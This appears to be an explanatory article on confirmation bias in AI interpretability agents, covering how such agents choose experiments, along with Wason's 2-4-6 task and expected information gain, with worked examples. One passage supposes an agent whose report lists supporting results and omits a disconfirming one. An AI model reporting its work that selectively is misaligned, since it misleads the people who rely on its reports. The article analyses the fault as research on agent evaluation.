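# Confirmation bias and experiment design in autonomous interpretability agents

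## Interpretability agents and the experiments they run

An interpretability agent is an AI system that explains what a part of another AI model does by running experiments on that model. It proposes an explanation, designs tests, reads the results and revises, usually with no human in between. Such agents are in demand because developers design a model's training process, but nobody plans the inner workings that training produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe recovering those workings as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and then check the guess. They treat every guess as a hypothesis until someone has tested it, and complain that researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions. Agents could do the checking on a scale that people cannot manage,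 but they could also bring to it the human failing of confirmation bias, a tendency to choose, read or report evidence in ways that favour the hypothesis already held. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, list confirmation bias among the faults of their agent, MAIA.

### Units, activations and interventions

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers, which the next layer uses in its own calculations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. If a neuron in an image model has an activation of 9 for a photograph of a dog and stays near 0 for a photograph of a car, researchers say that it fires on the dog. Image neurons often produce a value for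 each region of the picture, so MAIA's software returns the highest value and highlights the region it came from. A unit is any part of the network that an investigator wants to explain. The target model is the network under study, as distinct from the model that drives the agent.

Single neurons are often hard to study because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any one input, and then reconstructs an approximation x̂ from f. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second penalises total feature activity. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one concept, but Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) caution in *SAGE* that many features still respond to several distinct patterns.

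A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one task. The term first meant connections between features, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), and later work extended it to larger components such as attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another.

The easiest evidence to get about a unit is its exemplars, the inputs from a large dataset that activate it most strongly. MAIA fetches fifteen images for each neuron, and Han and colleagues start from ten passages of text for each feature. Exemplars show what accompanies a high activation but not what causes it. They can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues note that exemplars often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction in activation space.

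To find causes, an investigator has to change something. The simplest method is to change the input, by editing the picture or writing a new sentence, and measure the activation. Other interventions change activations inside the network. Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero, which suggests whether the model needs that unit on the inputs tested. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations, which suggests whether the feature is enough to cause a behaviour in that context. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a label is not evidence by itself; the feature's activations have to fit it, and ablation or steering has to change the model's behaviour as expected.

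Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that tells the two prompts apart. (Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give causal tracing and interchange intervention as other names for the same technique.)

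The pair of prompts limits what a patching experiment can reveal. Sharkey and colleagues point out, for a similar pair about France and Italy, that the method misses whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An experimenter who only swaps one city for another will never find the components that make the answer a city, however many swaps they run.

### The loop

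An agent begins with some initial evidence. *AnyBottle* (2026), a system for labelling visual concepts in image models, uses a MAIA-style agent whose instructions list tools for fetching exemplars, generating images from written prompts, editing existing images, and measuring the unit's activation on any image. Agents that study circuits start from different material. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give their agent the results of two standard analyses on ten prompts. One shows which earlier words an attention head draws on, and the other shows which words the model's intermediate calculations would favour as output.

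The agent forms one or more hypotheses from this evidence. Haklay and colleagues ask for three to five in each round, and Han and colleagues begin with four for each feature. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) works on one at a time.

The agent then chooses an experiment, and the systems differ in how it does this. For each hypothesis, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes twelve prompts that should activate the feature and twelve matched prompts that should not. Han and colleagues' system writes text that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis is correct. Khan and colleagues require their agent to write down, before running the experiment, which result would support the hypothesis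 and which would refute it. The *AnyBottle* instructions call for small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time and let the agent choose their content.

Ordinary software runs the experiment and returns the result, and the agent decides what the result means for the hypothesis. In Khan and colleagues' system, a refuted hypothesis goes back to the agent as context for the next attempt. Han and colleagues' agent can accept, reject or refine an explanation. When the activations flatly contradict a prediction, it can also keep the explanation and write a new test to find out why the expected response did not appear. This last option is reasonable when the test text was badly written, but it also lets the agent keep a wrong explanation for another round of testing.

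The *AnyBottle* agent may stop experimenting "when confident", and it receives a prompt to conclude after 25 rounds. In the experiments of Haklay and colleagues, a run ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis without requesting another experiment, and runs averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando end a run early only if the leading hypothesis has stabilised and no new counterexamples turn up. An agent that has seen only supporting results will tend to be confident, so if it can stop when confident, it will be able to stop soonest when its tests have been weakest.

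Finally, the agent writes a report, typically a short description of the unit with a summary of the evidence. The software may also keep the trajectory, which is the full ordered record of hypotheses, experiments, results and revisions.

### One-shot labelling

The older approach, still common, is one-shot labelling, in which a model describes a fixed set of examples with no way to obtain others. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) did this for image neurons with a captioning system trained on human descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), the best-known case, used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2. The pipeline in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) is typical of more recent practice. For each feature, it collects a set of texts on which the feature is active and an equal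 number on which it is inactive, has a language model name the concept present only in the first set, and then checks the label on new texts.

The resulting labels are often too broad. One feature in the language model Qwen3-4b had the one-shot label "English negative contractions", identified by "n't". When Han and colleagues' agent tested it, the feature responded to "can't" but stayed at zero for "won't" and "don't". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluated GPT-4's explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

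Agents can ask for the missing example, but the evidence that this makes them much better than one-shot systems is mixed. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent with a one-shot system on six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and the two matched the human explanations about equally well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report a clearer gain. They let an agent revise a one-shot label up to four times and ranked all the candidates on seven metrics. A revised label came first for about 64, 79 or 83 percent of features, depending on the model that drove the agent. But the revisions also had more entries in the ranking. With four revisions and one original, as in one of their case studies, a random ranking would put a revision first 80 percent of the time. Being able to experiment may well help, but these figures alone do not establish that, and much depends on which experiments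 the agent runs.

### When the agent picks the evidence

In one-shot labelling, a fixed rule selects the inputs. The rule may select poorly, for instance by taking exemplars only from the top of a unit's range, but the selection does not depend on the label the model then proposes, and anyone can read the rule and change it. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first agents that choose their own inputs. It notes that earlier systems captioned input–output pairs that someone had already selected, whereas its agent "generates the data itself". The evidence therefore depends on the agent's hypothesis. An agent that suspects a unit responds to dogs will make pictures of dogs. If that guess is wrong, it still shapes the sample that ought to expose the error, so a long run of successful predictions may reflect how the agent picks its tests more than how the unit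 behaves.

Suppose, for example, that a unit in a vision model fires on a picture of a coral reef with fish. Four hypotheses fit: the unit responds to underwater scenes, to any water, to blue images, or to fish. Assume that exactly one of them is right and that the unit always behaves as that hypothesis predicts. The table shows the probability the agent initially gives each hypothesis and what each hypothesis predicts for five pictures the agent could generate.

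| The unit responds to | Starting probability | Coral reef with fish | Murky green water below the surface, no fish | Brown river seen from the bank | Blue wall | Fish on a white plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| underwater scenes | 0.4 | fires | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| any water | 0.3 | fires | fires | fires | silent | silent |
| blue images | 0.2 | fires | silent | silent | fires | silent |
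| fish | 0.1 | fires | silent | silent | silent | fires |

The agent favours the hypothesis that the unit responds to underwater scenes, and the obvious test is to generate another image of a reef. The unit fires. It fires again for a reef with different coral, one with a shoal of yellow fish, and one seen from a steeper angle. After ten reef images, all of which make the unit fire, the agent writes "underwater scenes" in its report.

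The agent has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right. Every reef was under water, blue and full of fish, so all four hypotheses predicted all ten results. The probabilities after the tenth reef are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a thousand more reefs like these would not change them. The label in the agent's report has a 0.6 chance of being wrong by the agent's own starting probabilities, although every experiment the report cites took place and came out as predicted.

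Repeated reef images can be useful outside this simplified set-up. If the unit had fired because of an oddity in the first picture, such as a watermark, the second reef image would have revealed this. Real activations also vary in strength, so an attentive agent might notice that the unit fires more strongly for bluer reefs. But for choosing among the four hypotheses, one image of a blue wall is more informative than any number of reef images, because the unit's response would either confirm the blue hypothesis or rule it out.

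Still, the murky green water complicates any simple rule against looking for agreement. The agent's favourite hypothesis predicts that the unit will fire for the water as well as for a reef, but if it doesn't fire for the water, the hypothesis is wrong. And a neuroscientist who wants to know what drives a neuron hardest looks for strong responses on purpose. Do interpretability agents mainly run experiments that they expect to agree with what they already believe? And would that be a fault if experiments are judged by the information they can be expected to yield, or if they are judged by the strength of the response they provoke?

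## What confirmation bias means when you choose your own evidence

The term "confirmation bias" covers several different faults. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) applies it to bias in both seeking and interpreting evidence. An agent that also decides when to stop and writes its own report can go wrong at those two steps as well. Such an agent might, for example, have labelled a unit in an image model "dogs".

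An agent may choose tests it expects to confirm its hypothesis. If it thinks a unit detects dogs, it may generate images of a spaniel, a terrier and a greyhound, but never a horse. The unit's responses are genuine, so any bias comes from the agent's choice of images.

The agent may read unclear results as support for its label. Suppose it has labelled a unit "dog", and the unit's activation reached 9 on the exemplars but reaches only 2 on some new pictures. If the agent counts a 2 as a response when the picture shows a dog and as background noise when it shows a horse, it will find support for its label whatever the unit does. The agent can also blame the picture when a dog leaves the unit silent. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that this can be rational, because a prediction also rests on auxiliary assumptions, which may deserve some of the blame when it fails. Suppose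 the agent gives its label a probability of 0.9 and knows that its image generator spoils one picture in five. Assume that the unit stays silent only for spoiled pictures if the label is right, and for all pictures if it is wrong. One silent result lowers the label's probability to 0.64, so the agent can reasonably keep the label and try again. A second lowers it to 0.26, and the agent should then stop blaming the generator.

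The agent may stop testing once the results agree with its hypothesis. For example, it might find that a unit activates for three dogs and report that it is confident, without checking whether the unit also activates for a horse.

The agent may also report only the evidence that agreed with its hypothesis. In this case it did try the horse, and the unit fired, but the report lists eleven dogs and leaves the horse out. Readers can find the error only if they read the trajectory.

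These faults can occur separately. An agent might generate only examples of dogs and still drop its label as soon as one fails. The debate over whether confirmation bias is a fault at all is mostly about the choice of tests, and it goes back to an experiment with three numbers.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down more triples, with a reason for each, and learned after every triple whether it fit the rule. They were told to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but 2, 4, 6 suggests something much more specific, such as even numbers going up by two.

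Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. One student who was wrong tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four fit the actual rule, which was that the numbers increase, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. None of her triples could have shown her the mistake, because any triple that fits her rule also fits the actual one.

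Wason scored the students by the ratio of triples that were incompatible with their stated reasons to triples that were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who succeeded and 0.24 for the 22 who failed, so the students who failed had mostly chosen triples that fit their own reasons. They also stopped early, with wrong announcements coming after 3.68 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for correct ones.

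The ratio is a rough measure of test choice because Wason compared each reason with every later triple as well as the one it was written for. A student who dropped an idea and moved on would keep adding incompatible triples to the count without trying to refute anything, and could add more of them in a longer run. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for language models, compares each triple only with the rule the model has just guessed, which is closer to a count of negative against positive tests.

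Three students repeated a rejected rule in new words. One of them, after learning that the rule was not "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", later announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule. Similarly, if an agent changes "dogs" to "canine animals" after a failed prediction, its trajectory will show a revision even though the hypothesis is the same.

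### Which tests can prove a label wrong

Wason designed the 2-4-6 task so that confirming evidence would mislead. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either testing cases that should lack the property if the hypothesis is true, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. The two strategies are equivalent in the 2-4-6 task because of its design, but not in general.

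A hypothesis can relate to the true rule in five ways, and that relation determines which tests can falsify it. The table keeps the label "dogs" fixed and varies what the unit really responds to.

| The label is | The unit really responds to | Positive tests (dogs) | Negative tests (anything else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly right | dogs | cannot falsify | cannot falsify |
| too narrow | all mammals | cannot falsify | can falsify: a horse fires |
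| too broad | poodles | can falsify: a greyhound is silent | cannot falsify |
| overlapping | brown animals | can falsify: a black dog is silent | can falsify: a brown horse fires |
| disjoint | cats | always falsify: every dog is silent | can falsify: a cat fires |

If the label is exactly right, every test result will be consistent with it, but proving it right would require testing every possible input. A disjoint label is unlikely in practice because the agent writes the label to fit exemplars that activated the unit. The other three cases are all plausible, and the agent has not established which one applies.

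The murky green water in the reef example is a positive test of the label "underwater scenes". It can falsify the label if the unit responds to blue images, which only partly overlap with underwater scenes, but not if the unit responds to any water. Positive tests showed that the label "English negative contractions", which Han and colleagues' agent corrected, was too broad. Negative tests could not have shown this if the feature responded only to some of those contractions. A benchmark can therefore favour positive or negative testing, depending on whether its hypotheses tend to be too broad or too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets up games in which most hypotheses are too narrow, and language models that made more negative tests won more of them.

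An investigator can even solve the 2-4-6 task with few negative tests. Klayman and Ha describe a version by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter, instead of answering yes or no, labeled triples that fit the original rule DAX and all others MED. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they formed a hypothesis about each category and ran positive tests of both. A positive test of the DAX hypothesis could also be a negative test of the MED hypothesis, and vice versa.

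### How often a test surprises

A test that can falsify a label may still be very unlikely to do so. Suppose a label covers 1 percent of all inputs, and the unit responds to 2 percent, including everything the label covers. Positive tests will always agree with the label. A random negative test uses an input from the 99 percent that the label excludes, and the unit responds to one in 99 of those. If an agent made one such test in each of 25 rounds, the point at which the *AnyBottle* agent is prompted to conclude, it would have about a 22 percent chance of finding the error.

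Now suppose that the label covers 2 percent of inputs and the unit responds to half of those and to nothing else. Each positive test has a 1 in 2 chance of revealing the error, so the chance that five would all miss it is only 1 in 32. Negative tests can't reveal this error, however many are run.

Both labels are wrong about the same number of inputs. Errors among the inputs a label covers are easier to find because there are few inputs to search, while errors outside the label could be almost anywhere.

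Klayman and Ha give a formula that connects the two kinds of test. Let h be the share of inputs that the label covers and t the share that activates the unit. Let z⁺ be the chance that a random positive test falsifies the label, and z⁻ the chance that a random negative test does. Then

z⁺ = 1 − t/h + z⁻(1 − h)/h.

For the narrow label this gives 1 − 2 + (1/99)(99) = 0, and for the broad one 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. If the label covers about the right share of inputs, so that h = t, the formula simplifies to z⁺ = z⁻(1 − t)/t. For a unit that responds to 1 percent of inputs, a positive test is then 99 times as likely to falsify a wrong label as a random negative test. Klayman and Ha think investigators usually study rare things, such as a disease, and usually know roughly how rare they are. If so, testing where the hypothesis predicts a "yes" is often the best way to find out it is wrong.

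Real units are noisy, and no short label fits one perfectly, so a single unexpected activation seldom refutes a label. Klayman and Ha allow for this by assuming that even the best possible hypothesis fails positive tests at some rate ε⁺. If P is the probability that the current hypothesis is the best possible, and z⁺ is the chance that a positive test falsifies it, then a positive test changes P by 2(z⁺ − ε⁺)P on average. A matching formula holds for negative tests, so the tester should choose the kind of test whose chance of falsifying the hypothesis is furthest above its unavoidable error rate. Half of the expected change comes from results that agree with the hypothesis, so agreement is also evidence, provided the test could have gone the other way.

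The right mix of positive and negative tests also depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to use the unit as a dog detector needs to know about dogs that don't activate it, which positive tests can find. But if the plan is to ablate the unit, it matters what else activates it, because ablation may also damage the model's handling of those inputs. Only negative tests, or a search through inputs already known to activate the unit, will find those other inputs.

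### The case for positive testing when rules are sparse

Later work turned Klayman and Ha's point about rare properties into a more general defence. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) reconsidered another of Wason's tasks. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 can refute the rule, yet people usually choose the E and the 4, or just the E. Oaksford and Chater judged these choices by how much information each card could be expected to yield. By that standard, the common choices are reasonable if vowels and even numbers are both rare. A vowel behind the 4 would then be a surprising coincidence unless the rule held, whereas the 7 would almost certainly have a consonant behind it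 whether or not the rule held.

Critics objected to both the standard and the psychological assumptions. Oaksford and Chater answered them in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), and a later review, *Optimal data selection*, concludes that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task.

Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, proved a stronger result for a narrower case. If each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence, positive testing is optimal both for gaining information and for falsifying the current hypothesis. If one hypothesis predicts that the next number is 16 and its rivals all predict other numbers, asking about 16 tests it against all of them at once. But a label like "dogs" fits thousands of different pictures, and its rivals fit many of the same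 ones, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

*Confirmation bias is rational when hypotheses are sparse* (Perfors and Navarro, 2009) describes a situation closer to an agent's, in which the investigator can think of only a few of the possible rules. If all the rules were known and equally likely, the best question would be one to which half of them predict "yes", since either answer would eliminate half. With 128 rules that each cover a fifth of all inputs, about 26 predict "yes" for a random input and 102 predict "no". A "yes" would eliminate four fifths of the rules, but the more likely "no" would eliminate only a fifth. An investigator who can think of only seven of the rules can't control how the other 121 split, but choosing an input for which those seven predict "yes" tends to bring the overall split closer to half. In Perfors and Navarro's simulation of such a game, positive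 testing eliminated rules faster than negative testing.

Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) report in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination* that Navarro and Perfors (2011) call a hypothesis sparse if it covers fewer than half of the relevant cases, and that the theory favours positive testing only when the possible hypotheses are sparse. To test whether people adjust to sparsity, Langsford and colleagues had 180 participants sort drawings of plankton. Participants could ask to see labelled members or non-members of a target category. Most often they asked for equal numbers of each, but they were more likely to prefer members when the category made up a quarter of the drawings than when it made up three quarters. The same comparison would help show whether an agent's positive tests reflect a judgement about the task or a habit.

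### Does the defence cover neurons and features?

So far, the defence applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are designed to be active only rarely. Single neurons vary more, but the defence also applies to those that respond strongly to only a few kinds of picture.

The size of the label is a problem for it. Agents often write their first label from the strongest exemplars, which may share something more specific than what the unit responds to. If a unit reaches 9 for dogs in snow and 4 for dogs anywhere else, its top fifteen images may all contain snow. When a feature responds to several distinct patterns, the one that activates it most strongly can fill the exemplars, leaving the others out of the label. In the formula, h is then smaller than t, and positive tests can lose all their advantage, as they did for the label that covered 1 percent of inputs, half of the 2 percent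 the unit responded to. Exemplars can also lead to labels that are too broad, as the contractions showed, and one label can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

Perfors and Navarro also assume that the rules are independent, so the investigator can't learn about one from another. Hypotheses about a unit are often nested, such as poodles, dogs, mammals and animals. Once fifteen poodles have made the unit fire, every hypothesis that excludes poodles becomes unlikely. The remaining hypotheses may each cover only a tiny share of all possible pictures, but they all predict that the next poodle will make the unit fire, just as all four hypotheses did for the next reef. A "yes" is valuable when most of the remaining hypotheses predict "no", and the exemplars have already removed most of the hypotheses that would.

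The defence therefore works best for a label of about the right breadth, and worst for a narrow label that the agent keeps testing on near-copies of its exemplars. Random negative tests are a poor remedy because they produce only one surprise in 99 tries. Wason recommended a more targeted test, which takes a case that is known to work and changes it as little as possible so that it no longer fits the hypothesis. For the label "dogs in snow", the agent would keep the dog and remove the snow. If the unit still fires, the label is too narrow.

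Klayman and Ha describe another method, the positive target test, which starts from cases known to have the property and checks whether the hypothesis covers them. In the 1-and-2-percent example, half of the inputs that activate the unit lie outside the label, so each check has a one-in-two chance of exposing the error. An agent could run a few thousand dataset inputs through the target model, draw a random sample of those that activate the unit, and check whether the label fits each one. At an activation rate of 2 percent, 2,500 inputs would yield about 50 to check. The sample has to come from the unit's whole activation range, because the agent wrote the label to fit the top exemplars. The sample also cannot include anything the dataset lacks.

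## Expected information gain as a standard for choosing experiments

An agent that keeps generating reefs learns nothing about which of its hypotheses is right. Banning positive tests would not solve this, because it would also rule out useful ones like the murky green water. The agent needs a way to compare experiments before running them. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment would reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, calculated from the hypotheses and probabilities the investigator already has.

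### Entropy and Bayes' rule

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If exactly one of several hypotheses is true, and they have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a single certain hypothesis has 0 bits. The four hypotheses about the reef unit, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, have 1.85 bits, a little under 2 because the agent already leans towards "underwater scenes".

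After seeing a result, the investigator updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescaling the products to add up to 1. Suppose the unit fires on the murky green water. "Underwater scenes" and "any water" both predicted this, so their products are 0.4 and 0.3, while those for "blue images" and "fish" are zero. Dividing by the total of 0.7 gives 0.57 and 0.43, and the entropy falls to 0.99 bits. If the unit stays silent instead, the probabilities of "blue images" and "fish" become 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits.

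### Lindley's measure

The agent doesn't know in advance which result it will get, but it can take an average. By its own probabilities the unit has a 0.7 chance of firing on the murky water, so the entropy it expects to be left with is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.92, or 0.97 bits. Subtracting that from 1.85 gives an expected information gain of 0.88 bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, as Loredo recounts in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, for experiments whose only purpose is to gain knowledge. With h for the hypothesis and r for the result, it is

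expected information gain = H(h) − Σ P(r) H(h | r),

where the sum runs over the possible results and H(h | r) is the entropy of the hypotheses after result r.

There is an easier way to calculate it. The total uncertainty about the hypothesis and the result together is the same whichever of the two the investigator learns first, so

H(h) + average H(r | h) = H(r) + average H(h | r).

Moving one term to each side gives

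H(h) − average H(h | r) = H(r) − average H(r | h).

The left side is Lindley's measure. The right side is the uncertainty about the result, minus whatever uncertainty would remain for someone who knew the true hypothesis. If the unit always does exactly what the true hypothesis predicts, that second term is zero, and the expected information gain is simply the entropy of the predicted response. For a unit that has a chance q of firing, this is

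q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit when q is one half. Loredo points out that a similar simplification applies whenever every available experiment is equally noisy, and puts the resulting advice as "we will learn the most by sampling where we know the least".

In one of Loredo's simulations, an astronomer estimates a planet's orbit from its star's velocity, measured at ten evenly spaced times. One more measurement, taken at the most informative time, shrinks the combined uncertainty about three properties of the orbit by a factor of about 5.8.

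*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) supports the choice of entropy by deriving expected information gain from a forecasting contest. Suppose investigators must state a probability for every hypothesis, and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one. The expected information gain of an experiment is the amount by which they should expect it to raise their score.

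### The reef example again

The table applies the formula to seven pictures the agent could generate, using the starting probabilities and assuming that the unit responds without noise.

| Picture | Hypotheses that predict a response | Chance that the unit fires | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reef with fish | all four | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Red car on a dry road | none | 0.0 | 0.00 |
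| Fish on a white plate | fish | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Blue wall | blue images | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Brown river seen from the bank | any water | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Murky green water below the surface, no fish | underwater scenes, any water | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Blue lake seen from the shore | any water, blue images | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The murky water is a positive test of the agent's favourite hypothesis, "underwater scenes", and the brown river is a negative test, yet both have the same expected information gain. The reef is also a positive test and the car a negative one, but neither provides any information, because all four hypotheses predict a response to the reef and no response to the car. The agent's mistake was to run tests for which all the hypotheses predicted the same result, and it could have made the same mistake by testing only pictures of cars.

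The lake is the best choice because it splits the probability evenly. If the unit fires, only "any water" and "blue images" remain, and a blue wall will distinguish between them. If it doesn't fire, "underwater scenes" and "fish" remain, and the murky water will distinguish between those.

Noise lowers expected information gain. Suppose the unit gives the wrong response 10 percent of the time, firing when it should be silent or the reverse. Even someone who knew the true hypothesis would then have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each result. The lake still has an even chance of making the unit fire, so its expected information gain is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. The reef now has a 0.9 chance of making the unit fire, so its result is also uncertain by 0.47 bits, but all of that uncertainty comes from noise and the gain is still zero. An agent that looked for surprising results without checking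 whether its hypotheses made different predictions about them could waste many experiments.

Noise also gives the agent some reason to repeat a test, but a different test can be more informative. If the unit fires on one lake, checking a second lake has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits. Testing the brown river would have an expected gain of 0.53 bits, because it separates the two hypotheses that are most probable after the first lake.

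### Designs that discriminate between models

Engineers and statisticians were working on the same problem in the 1960s. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, proposed a procedure for cases where theory suggests several possible mechanisms for a phenomenon, each leading to a different mathematical model. The procedure chooses experiments one after another to tell the models apart. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, explain that it starts from Lindley's measure, the expected reduction in entropy from an experiment. Because that measure involved a difficult integral, Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it instead. The bound is calculated by multiplying a measure of how far apart each pair of models' predictions are by the probabilities of both models, then adding up the results for all pairs.

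For the lake with 10 percent noise, the bound is 1.27 bits, which is more than any yes-or-no result can provide, but it ranks the pictures in the same order as the exact measure. The bound can be misleading in other cases. Meeter and colleagues warn that two models with very different predictions can dominate the sum even when both are improbable, so the experimenter may gather evidence about hypotheses that earlier results had almost ruled out.

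One test of the procedure used a puzzle in which one coin in a set is biased differently from the others and the experimenter has to find it. For three or more coins, Box and Hill's criterion reduces to always tossing the coin that is currently most likely to be the odd one, so every toss is a positive test of the leading hypothesis. In one set of simulations, the odd coin landed heads 45 percent of the time and the rest 50 percent. With three coins, finding the odd one took an average of 1,518 tosses under this rule, compared with 2,695 when the experimenter picked coins at random. With twelve coins, it took 6,060, compared with 24,206. None of these runs ended with the wrong coin.

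For some other coin biases, though, tossing the strongest rival is more efficient than tossing the favourite. In one case with three coins, Box and Hill's rule took 140 tosses on average, while a rule that tossed the strongest rival took 115. An auditor who saw an agent repeatedly test its favourite hypothesis could not tell from that alone whether the agent was biased. The auditor would also have to work out how informative the alternative tests would have been.

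### Other measures of a useful question

Information is not the only thing an investigator might want from a test. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compares it with several measures that psychologists have used:

- Probability gain is the expected increase in the chance of naming the right hypothesis.
- Impact is the average amount by which the result will change the probabilities, in either direction.
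- Diagnosticity is the expected size of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other.

In the reef example, impact ranks the pictures exactly as information does, but probability gain ranks them differently. An agent that had to choose a hypothesis without further tests would choose "underwater scenes" and be right with probability 0.4. Testing the brown river would raise that probability to 0.7, because the agent would identify "any water" with certainty if it was the answer and could otherwise still choose "underwater scenes". Testing the murky water would raise it only to 0.6, although both pictures have an expected information gain of 0.88 bits. If the unit fires on the murky water, the two most probable hypotheses both remain, which matters little if the agent can run another test but a good deal if it has to write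 its report.

Nelson describes an experiment by Baron, Beattie and Hershey in which this difference affected how the researchers judged participants. The participants rated medical tests for a patient with one of three diseases, and they gave positive ratings to some tests that could not improve the chance of a correct diagnosis, which the researchers called "information bias". Nelson calculated that several of those tests did provide information, so the supposed bias would largely disappear if the tests were judged by the information they provide.

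A more serious defect of diagnosticity is that it assigns infinite value to any chance of a conclusive result. In one of Nelson's examples, a creature is a glom with probability 0.7 and otherwise a fizo. Almost all fizos wear a hula hoop and almost no gloms do, so asking about the hoop identifies the creature 99.99 percent of the time. One glom in 10,000 drinks tea, and no fizo does. The investigator will almost certainly learn nothing by asking about tea. But diagnosticity ranks that question above the one about the hoop, because there are 7 chances in 100,000 that the creature drinks tea and must therefore be a glom. An auditor would make a similar mistake by giving an agent credit for every test that could conclusively falsify its label, however unlikely that result was.

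The choice of measure matters more often when there are more questions to choose from. In Nelson's simulations with two equally likely categories, the measures ranked the questions differently in 7 percent of cases with two questions and in more than 99 percent with fifteen. Nelson also asked 151 students to rank questions that the measures ranked very differently. About a third of the students matched the ranking by information gain exactly, about a quarter matched the ranking by probability gain, which in that experiment was the same as the ranking by impact, and none matched the ranking by diagnosticity.

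All of these measures are averages over possible results, so an agent can choose a good test and still end up less certain. When the agent that gave its "dog" label a probability of 0.9 saw that the unit stayed silent for a dog, the label's probability fell to 0.64 and the agent's entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. The agent was right to become less certain, and the test was still a reasonable choice, with an expected gain of 0.21 bits. An auditor who scored tests by how much certainty they actually produced would count this one against the agent.

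### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious problem is that the true hypothesis may not be on the list. Suppose the reef unit responds to both water and cars, as a neuron that responds to several unrelated things might. The red car is then the picture most likely to reveal the error, but expected information gain ranks it last. Loredo worried that the method might steer investigators away from the places where they should look for departures from their model in this way.

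*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports that such systems occasionally get stuck choosing similar experiments and collect poor data as a result. Its extreme example is an investigator who assumes that a relationship is a straight line. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. An agent that assumed a unit's activation rose steadily with the amount of blue in a picture would test only pictures with no blue and entirely blue pictures, so it would never discover that the activation peaked halfway.

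According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), collecting more data reduces the influence of the starting probabilities but generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong model.

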